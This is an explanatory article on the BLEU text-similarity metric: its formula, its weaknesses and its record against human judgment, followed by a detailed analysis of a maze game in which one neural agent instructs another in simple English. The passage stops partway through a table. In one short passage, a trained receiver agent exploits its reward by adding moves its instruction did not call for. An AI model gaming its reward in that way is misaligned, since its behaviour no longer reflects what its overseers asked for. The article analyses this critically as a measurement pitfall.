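# BLEU Scores and Task Success: Judging Machine-Written Instructions by Their Wording or by Their Results

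## How BLEU is computed and what it was built for

People can judge a machine-written text by comparing it with a text they already accept as correct, or by checking whether a reader can use it to do what it was written for. BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", is the best-known measure of similarity between texts. It counts the short runs of words that a machine's text shares with one or more human-written texts and turns the counts into a score from 0 to 1. Researchers at IBM designed it for machine translation, and others later applied it to captions, summaries, directions and the messages that artificial agents send each other. In many of those later uses somebody has to act on the text, and a high score might not mean that the reader can do the task.

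*BLEU*, the 2002 paper by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, describes human evaluation of machine translation as expensive and slow. It could take weeks or months, and the labour could not be reused for the next evaluation. Developers, meanwhile, changed their translation systems daily and needed to know which changes had helped. The paper offered BLEU as an automatic "understudy" for human judges when developers want quick or frequent checks.

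Papineni and colleagues built BLEU on the premise that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. This requires a collection of good human translations, called reference texts, and a numerical measure of closeness. They adapted the word error rate, a measure already used in speech recognition, so that a translation could use different words or a different order without losing all credit.

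### Counting shared word sequences

BLEU compares texts by their n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A single word is a unigram, a pair is a bigram, and BLEU normally goes up to runs of four. For each length, the calculation starts with precision, the share of n-grams in the machine's text that also appear in a reference text. Position doesn't matter, so a bigram at the start of the machine's sentence can match one at the end of the reference.

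Papineni and colleagues illustrate this with two English translations of one Chinese sentence. The fluent one reads "It is a guide to action which ensures that the military always obeys the ..." The garbled one reads "It is to insure the troops forever hearing the activity guidebook that party direct." Of the 18 words in the fluent version, 17 (all but "obeys") occur in at least one of three human reference translations, compared with 8 of the 14 words in the garbled version. The gap is wider for bigrams, or two-word sequences. The fluent version matches 10 of 17, and the garbled version matches only 1 of 13, "it is". The rest of the table gives the same counts for sequences of three and four words.

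| Shared n-grams | Fluent translation | Garbled translation |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 17 of 18 | 8 of 14 |
| Two-word runs | 10 of 17 | 1 of 13 |
| Three-word runs | 7 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Four-word runs | 4 of 15 | 0 of 11 |

In the authors' reading, single-word matches mostly reflect adequacy, meaning whether the content is there, and longer matches reflect fluency.

Plain precision can reward an output for repeating a word. If a machine outputs "the the the the the the the" and the references are "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat", all seven words occur in a reference, so precision is 7/7. BLEU prevents this by clipping, which counts a word at most as many times as it occurs in the single reference that uses it most. "The" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, so the clipped precision is 2/7. BLEU clips n-grams of every length in the same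 way.

### From four precisions to one score

A test set usually has hundreds of sentences. BLEU does not score each one and average the results. It pools the counts first:

p_n = (clipped n-gram matches, summed over all sentences) ÷ (n-grams in the machine's text, summed over all sentences)

This leaves four precisions, p₁ to p₄, which shrink quickly as n grows, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect the single-word precision. Papineni and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean, the fourth root of the four numbers' product. It agreed slightly better with their human judges than an ordinary average did. Agreement was best with runs of up to four words, though maximums of three and five came close.

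There is one more way to cheat, which is to write very little. The two-word output "of the" has a single-word precision of 2/2 and a bigram precision of 1/1 against the references about the party. The usual remedy is recall, the share of the reference's words that the machine's text recovers. With several references recall goes wrong, though. If three translators wrote "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", then "I always invariably perpetually do" recovers the most words and is the worst sentence. Papineni and colleagues used a brevity penalty (BP) instead. Let c be the total length of the machine's text. For each sentence, find the reference whose length is closest to the machine's sentence, and let r be the sum of those lengths. Then

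BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

A text a tenth shorter than its references keeps about 89% of its score, and one half as long keeps about 37%. Texts that run too long need no penalty of their own, because the surplus words already lower the precisions. The whole formula is

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ w_n log p_n), with n running from 1 to N.

The standard settings are N = 4 and equal weights w_n of 1/4, which make the exponential equal to the geometric mean of the four precisions. For the fluent translation above, the fourth root of 17/18 × 10/17 × 7/16 × 4/15 is about 0.50, and there is no penalty because one reference is also 18 words long. The garbled translation scores exactly 0 because it has no three-word match, which makes the product 0.

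### Settings that move the score

A sentence most readers would accept scored 0.50, so a BLEU score is not a percentage of correctness, though many papers multiply it by 100 and write 27 for 0.27. The score also depends on choices unrelated to the quality of the text.

A BLEU score depends partly on the number of references, because more references give a translation's n-grams more chances to match. On about 500 sentences from 40 news stories, Papineni and colleagues scored the same human translator at 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. They advised caution even in rough comparisons between tests with different numbers of references.

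The weights matter as much. With all the weight on single words, the fluent translation's score rises from 0.50 to 0.94 and the garbled one's from 0 to about 0.50. Word order hardly affects the score under those weights. This is relevant to experiments that depart from the standard, such as the maze-game study in the next section.

In a single short message, it is common for no four-word run to match. Papineni and colleagues thought a zero would be extremely rare over a large test set, where some four-word run will nearly always match. Programs handle zero counts by smoothing, which replaces them with small invented values. One widely used method treats the first zero as half a match, the next as a quarter of a match, and so on, which raises the garbled translation's score from 0 to 0.07. For short texts, a large part of a low score can come from the smoothing method.

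Pooling and averaging also give different scores. As a two-sentence test set, the translations above score 0.30 when properly pooled, while the average of their separate scores is 0.25. Researchers average anyway when it is convenient. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) did so to save computation in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, and noted that the shortcut is "technically incorrect" for BLEU.

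The least visible setting is how a program splits text into words, such as whether a comma counts as a word and whether "don't" is one word or two. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) compared commonly used configurations and found that the score for the same output could vary by as much as 1.8 points on the 100-point scale. The main cause was how researchers prepared the reference texts. Papers often left this out, so readers could not compare their scores. Post released a program, SacreBLEU, that standardizes the preparation, and many translation researchers now use it.

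### The evidence that the score tracks human opinion

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on five Chinese-to-English "systems", three of them commercial programs and two of them human translators. One translator was a native speaker of English and the other was a native speaker of neither language. Scored against two reference translations, the programs got 0.0527, 0.0829 and 0.0930, the non-native translator 0.1934, and the native speaker 0.2571. To check that the gaps weren't due to chance, the researchers split the 500 test sentences into 20 blocks of 25 and scored each block separately. Even the small gap between the two better programs passed this check.

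They then recruited two groups of ten judges, none of them professional translators. One group were native English speakers, who rated only how readable and fluent the English was. The other group were native Chinese speakers who had lived in the United States for several years. Every judge saw the same 250 pairs, each a Chinese sentence with one of its five translations, and rated the translation from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

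The correlation between BLEU and the average rating was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of measurements move together. At 1, every rise in one goes with a proportional rise in the other. Around 0, the two have little or no straight-line relationship. Some versions, such as Spearman's and Kendall's, consider only whether the two measurements put things in the same order.

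Those high correlations rest on only five points, for three weak programs and two people who scored at least twice as high. Any measure that could tell the programs of 2002 from human translators would have correlated well with the judges' ratings. The higher correlation is with judges who rated readability alone. The bilingual judges, who could check the meaning, could not reliably separate the two human translators, although the translators' BLEU scores were far apart. None of the twenty judges had to follow an instruction, find a place or make a decision using what they read, so the experiment relates BLEU to people's opinions of a text but doesn't test what they could do with it.

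The correlations also concern averages over many sentences. Papineni and colleagues noted in a footnote that "scores on individual sentences will often vary from human judgments." Their example is a system that writes "East Asian economy" where every reference has "economy of East Asia". The phrase is fine, but its longer n-grams fail to match. They argued that such accidents affect all systems alike and cancel out over a large test set, but this doesn't help someone judge a single message.

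### Better translation without a better score, and the reverse

Within a few years, translation researchers were tuning their systems to raise BLEU and presenting higher scores as better translation, often without showing any translated sentences. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) argued that a higher score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

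Their argument that it isn't sufficient follows from the formula. BLEU takes account of word order only through matching n-grams, so anyone can cut the machine's text wherever two neighbouring words don't form a matching bigram and shuffle the pieces without losing a match. A text of k words with b matching bigrams falls into k − b pieces, which gives (k − b)! orderings with at least the same number of matches. Their example is a sentence about a prisoner's flight to Miami, with 18 words (counting punctuation) and 10 matching bigrams. It has 8! = 40,320 such orderings, nearly all of them gibberish. For some sentences in a 2005 evaluation, the number passed 10^73. A system could also replace words that match nothing, such as "when" and "taken" in the Miami sentence, with "black" and "helicopters" without lowering its score.

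BLEU also counts every word equally, even when one word determines whether the instructions work. Suppose the reference directions are "turn left at the church and then walk on to the bridge". Changing "left" to "right" still gives a score of 0.83, although it sends walkers the wrong way. A correct paraphrase, "take the left turn by the church and carry on until you reach the bridge", scores 0, or 0.14 with the smoothing recipe described above.

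Callison-Burch and colleagues found much the same thing in real output. Two systems had translated a news sentence about an Iranian minister who was boycotting a conference, and their translations had similar numbers of n-gram matches with the reference. The first matched 27 single words, 20 bigrams, 15 trigrams and 10 four-word sequences, and the second matched 24, 19, 15 and 12. The first left out the boycott, while the second included it, writing "will not attend" where the reference has "would boycott". Human judges gave the first 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy, and the second 5 and 4.

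The claim that a translation can be better without a higher BLEU score rests on two cases. One is the 2005 Arabic-to-English evaluation run by NIST, the US standards agency, in which the entry that human judges ranked 1st came 6th by BLEU. English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced it by choosing among machine-made phrases and editing the result. The other six entries came from fully automatic statistical systems trained on the same data, and most of their developers had tuned them to raise BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues report the agreement between BLEU and the human judges as R², the square of the correlation. When they added the edited entry to the six automatic ones, R² fell from 0.87 to 0.14 for adequacy and from 0.742 to 0.002 for fluency.

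A single outlier can distort a correlation, so a further experiment compared Systran, a translation program built on hand-written rules, with a statistical system trained on only 1/64 of the available data. The statistical system scored slightly higher on BLEU. Three judges rated each system's English translations of 300 French sentences, and they rated Systran's far higher than expected from its BLEU score.

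They still thought BLEU suitable for tracking gradual changes to one system, for comparing systems that work in similar ways, and for tuning parameters until a better metric was available. They thought it unsuitable for comparing systems with very different designs, or for detecting improvements that n-gram matching doesn't capture. The same limits apply to using BLEU on agents' messages, where the comparison may be between a human guide and a neural network that learned to talk by playing a game. A later review by Ehud Reiter, discussed with the descriptions of objects, examines whether BLEU is valid outside translation.

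### Other overlap metrics

Several metrics related to BLEU also score a text by what it shares with references. Four of them appear in the cases that follow.

- METEOR matches single words, accepts shared stems and synonyms, and takes recall into account as well as precision.
- ROUGE, which researchers mostly use for summaries, emphasises recall: how much of the reference reappears in the machine's text.
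- CIDEr, made for image captions, compares a caption's n-grams with those of many human captions and gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the collection.
- SPICE, also made for captions, breaks each caption into objects, attributes and relations and measures how many of them match.

Callison-Burch and colleagues expected METEOR to share BLEU's trouble to some degree, because it too is a rough measure of similarity.

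### Where BLEU stands now

Until recently, virtually every machine translation paper reported BLEU as its main result, according to the thesis *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), which still considers it good at identifying poor translations and detecting large improvements. However, when WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, published the findings of its 2022 competition for evaluation metrics, the title included the words "Stop Using BLEU", as listed in the survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025). For WMT's main translation contest, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranked the entries using automatic metrics, but told entrants that human evaluation, "which is more reliable", would replace that ranking.

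BLEU remains a baseline for newer metrics, which do not always beat it. In the 2025 competition, Lavie and colleagues measured how often each metric agreed with human raters about which of two translation systems was better. BLEU scored 0.770 and GPT-4.1, a language model used as a judge, scored 0.849. A control that was given only the source text, and so had no information about the quality of the translations, scored 0.509. On individual passages, BLEU scored 0.543 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.489, while chrF, a similar metric that counts runs of letters instead of words, scored 0.554. The organisers had not expected such simple metrics to do so well. They suggested that the difficult source texts they had chosen, the longer passages or the wider spread of languages might explain it. Still, 0.543 is only a modest result, since another control that was given only the translation scored 0.494.

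By 2026 the language-model judges had pulled ahead. WMT (2026) again listed BLEU among its baselines, along with spBLEU, which applies the same formula to fragments of words. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's translation team, reproduces the results. Averaged over whole systems and single passages, the best language-model judges scored about 0.83, chrF 0.746 and spBLEU 0.725. Most of spBLEU's shortfall came from single passages, where it scored 0.566 against 0.736 for the leading official entry, compared with 0.885 against 0.924 on whole systems. This is consistent with the 2002 footnote about individual sentences.

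For less common languages, automatic metrics agree with human judgment unevenly. Across 60 translations of the ancient physician Galen, *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports a correlation with experts' scores of 0.45 for BLEU, 0.53 for METEOR and 0.34 for ROUGE. BERTScore, which compares words by the meaning a language model assigns them in context, reached 0.75. With so few translations, the margins are wide (0.22 to 0.63 for BLEU). In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU's agreement with human rankings was close to random for translation from Spanish into Esperanto and moderate in the other direction. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compares three language models translating into Hausa. Claude had the highest BLEU score, but people preferred GPT-4o. Overlap metrics are still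 in official use. According to one entrant's account, *alkhder at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), an October 2026 contest in translating English dialogue into Arabic dialects published its results in spBLEU and a variant of chrF.

*Beyond BLEU* (2026), a paper on sign language translation, measures how much BLEU depends on wording. Across sentences that people had worded differently without changing the content, BLEU fluctuated by 7.7 points, nearly half the 16.5-point gap between a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. The paper proposes a score that generates questions from the reference and rates a translation by how well it supports the answers, which goes some way towards judging a translation by its use rather than its likeness to the reference. On sentence pairs that people had graded into four bands by closeness of meaning, this score rose from 9 in the lowest band to 72 in the highest,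 while BLEU rose from 9 to 14.

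## A maze game in which one agent instructs another

The IBM researchers who designed BLEU checked it against people's opinions of a text. BLEU can also be compared with results, using a small experiment that Eloff and Engelbrecht (2021) describe in *Toward Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Agents that Communicate Through Text-Based Natural Language*. They recorded both how closely a machine's instructions matched reference texts and how often the reader of those instructions reached its destination. The experiment used a computer version of Blind Leads, a team-building exercise in which a guide talks a blindfolded partner through a course. One program, the sender, has a map of a maze and writes short instructions. Another, the receiver, has no map and turns the instructions into moves.

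Eloff and Engelbrecht, of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, hoped that robots could one day coordinate in words that people understand instead of streams of numbers. Agents in earlier navigation experiments had made up their own signals, so the two researchers gave theirs an English vocabulary. Their networks are tiny by 2026 standards, which makes it easier to trace where the agents' success came from.

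### The game and the two networks

Each of the six mazes is a grid of 8 by 8 squares, some open and some walled. The receiver starts on a random square. In each round the sender gets the current state of the maze and writes a message of four words from a vocabulary of 31, such as "Move up three blocks". The receiver turns the message into a short sequence of moves (north, south, east, west or no move), and the sender then writes a new message for the new position. The pair loses if the receiver does not reach the goal within 100 steps. Four-word messages from this vocabulary can take 923,521 forms, nearly all of them nonsense.

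The sender's network takes in three grids, which mark the walls, the receiver's position and the goal. Two convolutional layers slide 3-by-3 filters over the grids to pick up local patterns and output 1,024 numbers, which another layer encodes as a summary of the situation. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that handles a sequence one item at a time while keeping an internal memory, then produces the four words in turn.

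The receiver consists of two GRUs. The first reads the message word by word, and its final memory state represents the whole message. The second converts that state into moves. The memory resets with every message, so the receiver's moves depend only on the current four words. It has no information about the walls, the goal or its own position except what those words convey.

### Rewards and a hand-coded partner

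Eloff and Engelbrecht trained both agents by Q-learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. For the receiver an action is a sequence of moves, and for the sender it is in effect a message. After each round, training shifts the estimate towards a target:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

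Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows, the maximum is taken over everything the agent could do next, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Training reduces the squared difference between y and Q(s, a). The agent sometimes tries a random sequence to keep finding alternatives.

Both agents received the same rewards. Reaching the goal added 1, each step subtracted 0.04, returning to a square already visited subtracted 0.25, and an invalid move, such as walking into a wall, subtracted 0.75. A three-step walk to the goal with no other penalties therefore scores 0.88, and one invalid move subtracts as much as almost 19 steps. None of these amounts depends on the wording of a message. Eloff and Engelbrecht proposed adding a grammar score to the reward in future work.

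The English came from a hand-coded program, which served as each agent's first partner. It finds a shortest route with A*, a standard search algorithm, and describes the moves in a phrase chosen at random from those that fit. To interpret a message, it finds the closest match in a list of known messages and carries out the moves attached to it. The closest match is the one with the smallest Levenshtein distance, which is the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The receiver learned by following the program's instructions, and the sender by writing instructions for the program to interpret.

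An interpreter that looks for the nearest known message can often act correctly on badly worded instructions. Suppose its list includes "move up three blocks" and "move down three blocks", and it counts edits in whole words. "Move up three three" is one edit from the right phrase and works perfectly. "Move three three blocks" is one edit from both phrases, so the receiver might go the wrong way. A sender trained on this interpreter therefore has a strong incentive to get the direction right, but no incentive to improve its wording once the nearest phrase is the right one.

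Eloff and Engelbrecht then joined the two trained agents, which had never worked together, to form the "untuned pair". They trained the receiver further on the sender's messages to form the "tuned pair". For comparison, they also built a single agent that connects the sender's view of the maze to the receiver's move generator without using words in between.

### Completion rates, rounds and BLEU

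They tested every combination on 2,000 games per maze. The random walker in the table chooses any valid move at each step.

| Maze | Random walker, completed | Sender with hand-coded interpreter, completed | Untuned pair, completed | Tuned pair, completed | Tuned pair, rounds | Tuned pair, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 3.45 | 0.801 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 3.01 | 0.888 |
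| 3 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 2.48 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 3.65 | 0.852 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 2.17 | 0.835 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.904 |

The hand-coded program, the single agent, and the receiver following the program's instructions all completed every maze (a rate of 1.00). The sender's rate was lower, at 0.89 to 0.96, even with the forgiving interpreter. When the trained sender instructed the trained receiver, the average fell to about 0.82. The receiver had seen only the program's well-formed phrases, and it had no rule for matching an odd message to the nearest sensible one.

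Retraining the receiver removed the failures on all six mazes and reduced the rounds needed per game from about 9 to between 2.0 and 3.7. The tuned pair averaged 2.79 rounds, compared with 2.81 for the hand-coded program and 2.98 for the single agent. The random walker took 49 to 71 rounds, but it makes only one move per round, so the gap in rounds exaggerates the gap in distance walked.

Eloff and Engelbrecht measured the wording with BLEU and reported it only for the tuned pair, whose messages averaged 0.853. Strings of randomly chosen vocabulary words averaged 0.242, a figure discussed in the next section. They changed BLEU's standard weights to three quarters on single words, a quarter on two-word runs, and none on longer runs, so word order counts for little. If all the individual words had matched, a score of 0.853 would mean that only about 53% of the two-word runs did. They noted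 that the grammar was not always perfect and attributed the high score to the limited vocabulary and simple instructions.

The reference texts were all the different sentences that the hand-coded program produced in 10,000 games, so BLEU measured similarity to one program's stock phrases. A clear instruction in words the program never used would score badly. The references also aren't matched to positions in the maze, so "Move down three blocks" gets a perfect score if the program ever wrote it, even when the goal is up. In the previous section's example of the church and the bridge, writing "right" for "left" at least lowered the score. Here a wrong direction may not lower the score at all, even though it can send the agent following it into a wall.

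### Success rose and the wording stayed where it was

The sender did not change during the last stage of training. From any given square, it wrote the same words before and after, apart from an occasional random choice. Average completion still rose from 0.82 to 1.00 because the receiver had changed. The English in the messages had not improved, so neither BLEU nor any other overlap metric applied to them could have detected the gain.

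BLEU may still be related to how well the messages worked for a reader who was not used to them. Across the six mazes, BLEU scores and the untuned pair's completion rates have a Spearman correlation of about 0.71. Maze 6 is highest on both and maze 2 is second on both. But with only six points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The correlation is about −0.32 for the hand-coded interpreter, which read the same sender's messages, so any link between BLEU and success seems to depend on the reader. Maze 1, for example, has the lowest BLEU score but ties for the sender's best result with that interpreter.

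The tuned pair completes every maze, including both maze 1, which has the worst wording, and maze 6, which has the best, so there are no differences in success to rank. The number of rounds varies with the maze. Ranking the six mazes by rounds gives the same order for the tuned pair as for the hand-coded program, and the correlation of that order with BLEU is only about −0.31.

### How an adapted receiver can use flawed messages

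A receiver can follow messages in bad English if different situations produce different messages, consistently enough for it to learn which moves each message calls for. If the sender always writes "move up three three" instead of "move up three blocks", a receiver that has been rewarded for moving up three squares after the incorrect message does just as well.

A recent paper states the condition exactly. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, study agents that each hold part of the relevant information and send each other probabilities instead of sentences. In their simplest case there are two possible actions, and the message is the sender's probability that one of them, call it action 1, is correct. They suppose that the sender distorts its real belief p in two ways. It exaggerates or understates its confidence by a factor c, and it leans towards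 the previous message, q, with a strength λ:

reported probability = ½ + c(p − ½) + λ(q − ½)

If c = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and the previous message was 0.8, a sender whose real belief is 0.3 reports 0.55. At face value, the message favours action 1, although the sender's evidence is against it. But a receiver that has the previous message and has learned the pattern can undo the distortion and recover exactly 0.3, without being told c or λ. Shi and colleagues prove that a predictor trained on enough past messages, paired with the correct answers, recovers the original belief for any positive c. The result extends to any invertible distortion, meaning one where no two beliefs lead to the same report once the previous message is fixed.

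The retrained maze receiver was in a similar position. It had the sender's messages and a reward that depended on whether it responded well. The proof doesn't cover mazes or four-word sentences, but it does show the limit of retraining. If the sender writes the same four words from two squares that require different moves, the receiver can't learn to tell the squares apart, because it has only the words. It can at best make a move that does little harm from either square and wait for the next message. Since the tuned pair completed every maze, its messages must have distinguished between most of the squares that required different moves.

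Messages adapted to one listener may not work for anyone else. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a speaker to describe one of two images so that a listener could pick it out. When the speaker and listener learned together only from task success, the listener chose correctly 98% of the time on the harder image pairs. People given the same messages chose correctly half the time, no better than chance.

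That speaker had no English, so a second experiment is more informative. Its speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target image, and the researchers varied how much of the two networks continued to learn from the shared reward. Between the least and the most joint learning, the trained listener's accuracy rose from 88% to 96%, while people's fell from 92% to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images. People had to guess, but the trained listener picked the right image because the pair had attached some further meaning to the phrase in training, perhaps a yellow hat. BLEU would give each of these messages a perfect score, since each is a human caption.

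Eloff and Engelbrecht used English with people in mind, but they did not test their messages on people. The untuned receiver is the closest thing in their data to an English speaker who has never met the sender. With this receiver, the sender's instructions worked 82% of the time on average, but only 68% of the time on maze 5.

### Checking the successes

The random walker reached the goal in 55% to 77% of games without any instructions, because the mazes are small, the limit of 100 steps is generous and some games start close to the goal. It did better than the untuned pair on maze 5, 77% to 68%, and was only four percentage points behind on maze 4. A completion rate of 70% in these mazes can therefore occur without any communication.

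The walker isn't a perfect baseline, since it knows which moves are valid and the receiver doesn't. A closer test would give the tuned receiver scrambled messages, or messages from a different game, and count how often it still got through the maze. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) show why such tests are needed by distinguishing positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the other agent does. In simple two-player games, they found trained agents whose messages carried information about their next action but had no effect on the other player. They recommend measuring a message's causal influence by keeping the situation fixed, swapping in other messages, and seeing how much the listener's behaviour changes.

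The maze receiver passes a crude version of this test by design. A receiver that ignored its messages would make the same moves in every round, so it could hardly reach the goal from every starting square. The tuned pair's score of 1.00 is therefore good evidence that the words conveyed directions, but weaker evidence that the receiver followed them as written.

In one of the paper's sample games, the instruction was to move down one block, but the receiver moved down and then left, which took it to the goal. Eloff and Engelbrecht call this an exploit. It probably arose because they trained the agents one maze at a time, with the goal always on the same square. If the receiver usually got "down one" on a square from which the goal lay down and to the left, it could learn to add the second move and collect the reward a round earlier. Part of the route would then be stored in the receiver rather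 than in the message. Such shortcuts may be why the tuned pair took slightly fewer rounds than the hand-coded program on mazes 1 and 2.

Lowe and colleagues warn of this difficulty, since a higher reward may come from better actions when agents can act on the world as well as talk. The 100% completion rate also applies to six familiar mazes with a fixed goal. The paper doesn't report how the pair would do in a new maze, where a memorised shortcut could lead into a wall.

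Newer maze experiments have the same problem in other forms. Shi and colleagues tested pairs of language models on 6-by-6 mazes in which each model had half of the map. The start is always at the top left and the goal at the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. A learned correction to the models' reported probabilities at least doubled their average success after four rounds of messages. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule did about as well by replacing any answer that favoured up or left with an even split between down and right. For GPT-5, the learned correction did slightly better than the rule, which suggests that GPT-5's messages contained more than the general direction of the goal. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) reports a random walker's success rate beside those of the language models for each maze and step limit.

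### From four words to speech and open conversation

Later in 2021, in *Towards Learning to Speak and Hear Through Multi-Agent Communication*, Eloff, Räsänen and colleagues replaced the written words with synthesised sounds sent through simulated noisy rooms, and found that the speaker learned to repeat itself in ways that helped the listener. In his master's thesis, *Learning to Speak and Hear Through Multi-Agent Communication* (2023), Eloff trained a speaker with a fixed listener on the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". The listener recognised the speaker's words 98.3% of the time, although its "left" stopped after the vowel.

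With language models, researchers no longer need a 31-word vocabulary, and those who use mazes now mostly judge the route rather than the wording. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models the kind of split 6-by-6 maze that Shi and colleagues later used, and had each model work on it by talking freely with a copy of itself. They chose mazes partly because a maze can be described in many equally correct ways, whereas anyone can check a route. BLEU therefore has no sensible reference text to use. Another model extracted the agreed moves from the conversation, and the researchers tried them under many possible coordinate systems so that an unusual notation wouldn't count as a failure.

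Almost all of the models did worse in pairs than alone, and poor English wasn't the cause. In one exchange, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column without saying so, and its partner read them as column and row. Both wrote fluent sentences, but they ended up with different mazes. The stronger model o3 opened its conversations by setting out a full notation, stating the starting position and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1-mini, which could also solve mazes alone, explained its symbols but proposed no notation, and did much worse in pairs.

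More text did not help either. When Shi and colleagues let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano pass on their full responses, including explanations, the success rate was close to zero. Corrected probabilities for the next move worked better. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of mazes of the same kind when it had the whole map.

*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Map Task, an established experiment on human conversation in which a guide with a marked route directs a follower whose map shows only the landmarks. It runs the task with GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and two open models, and scores the result by how accurately the follower draws the route. It also measures aspects of the conversation, such as how efficiently the pair communicates, but none of the measures it describes for this task compares the guide's wording with a reference.

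## What a comparison with random word sequences shows

Eloff and Engelbrecht compared the tuned pair's average BLEU score of 0.853 with the score of random word sequences, 0.242. The random score estimates what a writer with no skill would get, which helps in interpreting BLEU because a high score may be easy to reach with a small vocabulary and many reference texts. The random sequences scored between 0.235 and 0.250 depending on the maze, far below the tuned pair's score on any maze, so chance in the sampling can't explain the gap. It is harder to tell what the agents learned that produced it. The abstract describes the result as "3.5 times the performance of the random baseline", which sounds like a measure of how well the agents communicate.

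### Why random words do not score zero

BLEU gives credit for every n-gram that occurs in a reference, including those that got there by luck. If a program picks each word at random from 31, the chance that a word matches is the share of the vocabulary that occurs anywhere in the references. The same goes for bigrams, of which 31 words can form 31 × 31 = 961. With the maze game's weights, random strings of the same length as the references therefore score roughly

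chance level ≈ (share of vocabulary words found in the references)^0.75 × (share of possible bigrams found there)^0.25

Suppose the references together contain all 31 words and 60 of the 961 bigrams. The first factor is then 1, the second is 0.062^0.25, and random strings score about 0.50. If the only reference is a four-word sentence, only 4 of the 31 words and 3 of the 961 bigrams can match, and random strings score about 0.05.

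The first figure is so high because the small exponent on bigrams turns a 6% match rate into a factor of 0.50. With BLEU's standard weights, random strings would score about 0.01 if the references consisted of 50 sentences with 70 different three-word runs, because they would almost never reproduce a run of three or four words. Changing the weights made BLEU workable for four-word messages, but it also raised the score of random strings.

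The way a program combines the scores matters just as much. The figure of 0.50 assumes that it pools the match counts over all the strings, as BLEU's designers intended. If it scores each string separately and averages, the same strings get about 0.14, because more than four in five contain no matching bigram and score 0. If it also smooths, counting each missing bigram match as half a match, the average rises to about 0.66. (All three figures ignore clipping, which lowers them slightly.)

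These illustrations use assumed reference sets. Eloff and Engelbrecht don't report how many sentences their set contained, whether they smoothed, or whether they pooled counts or averaged scores, so nobody can recompute their 0.242 from the paper. If they pooled counts and their references contained all 31 words, a score of 0.242 would require the references to contain only about 3 different bigrams, far fewer than sentences using 31 words would normally have. So either the references left out part of the vocabulary or the researchers averaged scores instead of pooling counts.

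Another choice is how to use several references. *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation* (2017) compares a text with each reference separately and keeps the best result, so a string can't combine matches from different references. That would lower the score of random strings too.

### Why a ratio to the baseline says little

The ratio of 3.5 depends on the baseline as much as on the agents. The same score of 0.853 would be 1.7 times a chance level of 0.50 and 17 times a chance level of 0.05. The baseline also limits the ratio. Perfect messages score 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 4.1 with a baseline of 0.242 or 2 with a baseline of 0.50.

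A chance-corrected score avoids both problems by measuring how much of the distance between chance and perfection a system has covered:

corrected score = (score − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level)

For the maze game this is (0.853 − 0.242) ÷ (1 − 0.242) = 0.81. Chance-level performance always gives 0 and a perfect score always gives 1. The result is also less sensitive to the baseline, since chance levels of 0.50 and 0.05 would turn 0.853 into 0.71 and 0.85. (In practice a different reference set would change the 0.853 as well.)

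The corrected score still doesn't mean that 81% of the messages, or even of the phrases, were right. BLEU doesn't rise in proportion to the number of matches. Under the maze game's weights, a system scores 0.32 if all of its individual words match but only 1% of its bigrams do, and 0.71 if 25% of its bigrams match.

### A phrasebook without a map

Even with the correction, the references come from every position in the maze, not just the current one, which is a deeper flaw. Suppose there are only two references, "move up three blocks" and "move down two blocks", and the receiver now needs to move up three blocks. The table gives the scores of four messages, first against both references and then against only the one that fits the situation.

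| Message | BLEU, both sentences as references | BLEU, matching sentence only | Right meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| move up three blocks | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| move down two blocks | 1.00 | 0.00 (0.38 if smoothed) | No |
| move down three blocks | 0.90 | 0.61 | No |
| up up up three | 0.45 | 0.45 | Yes, in bad English |

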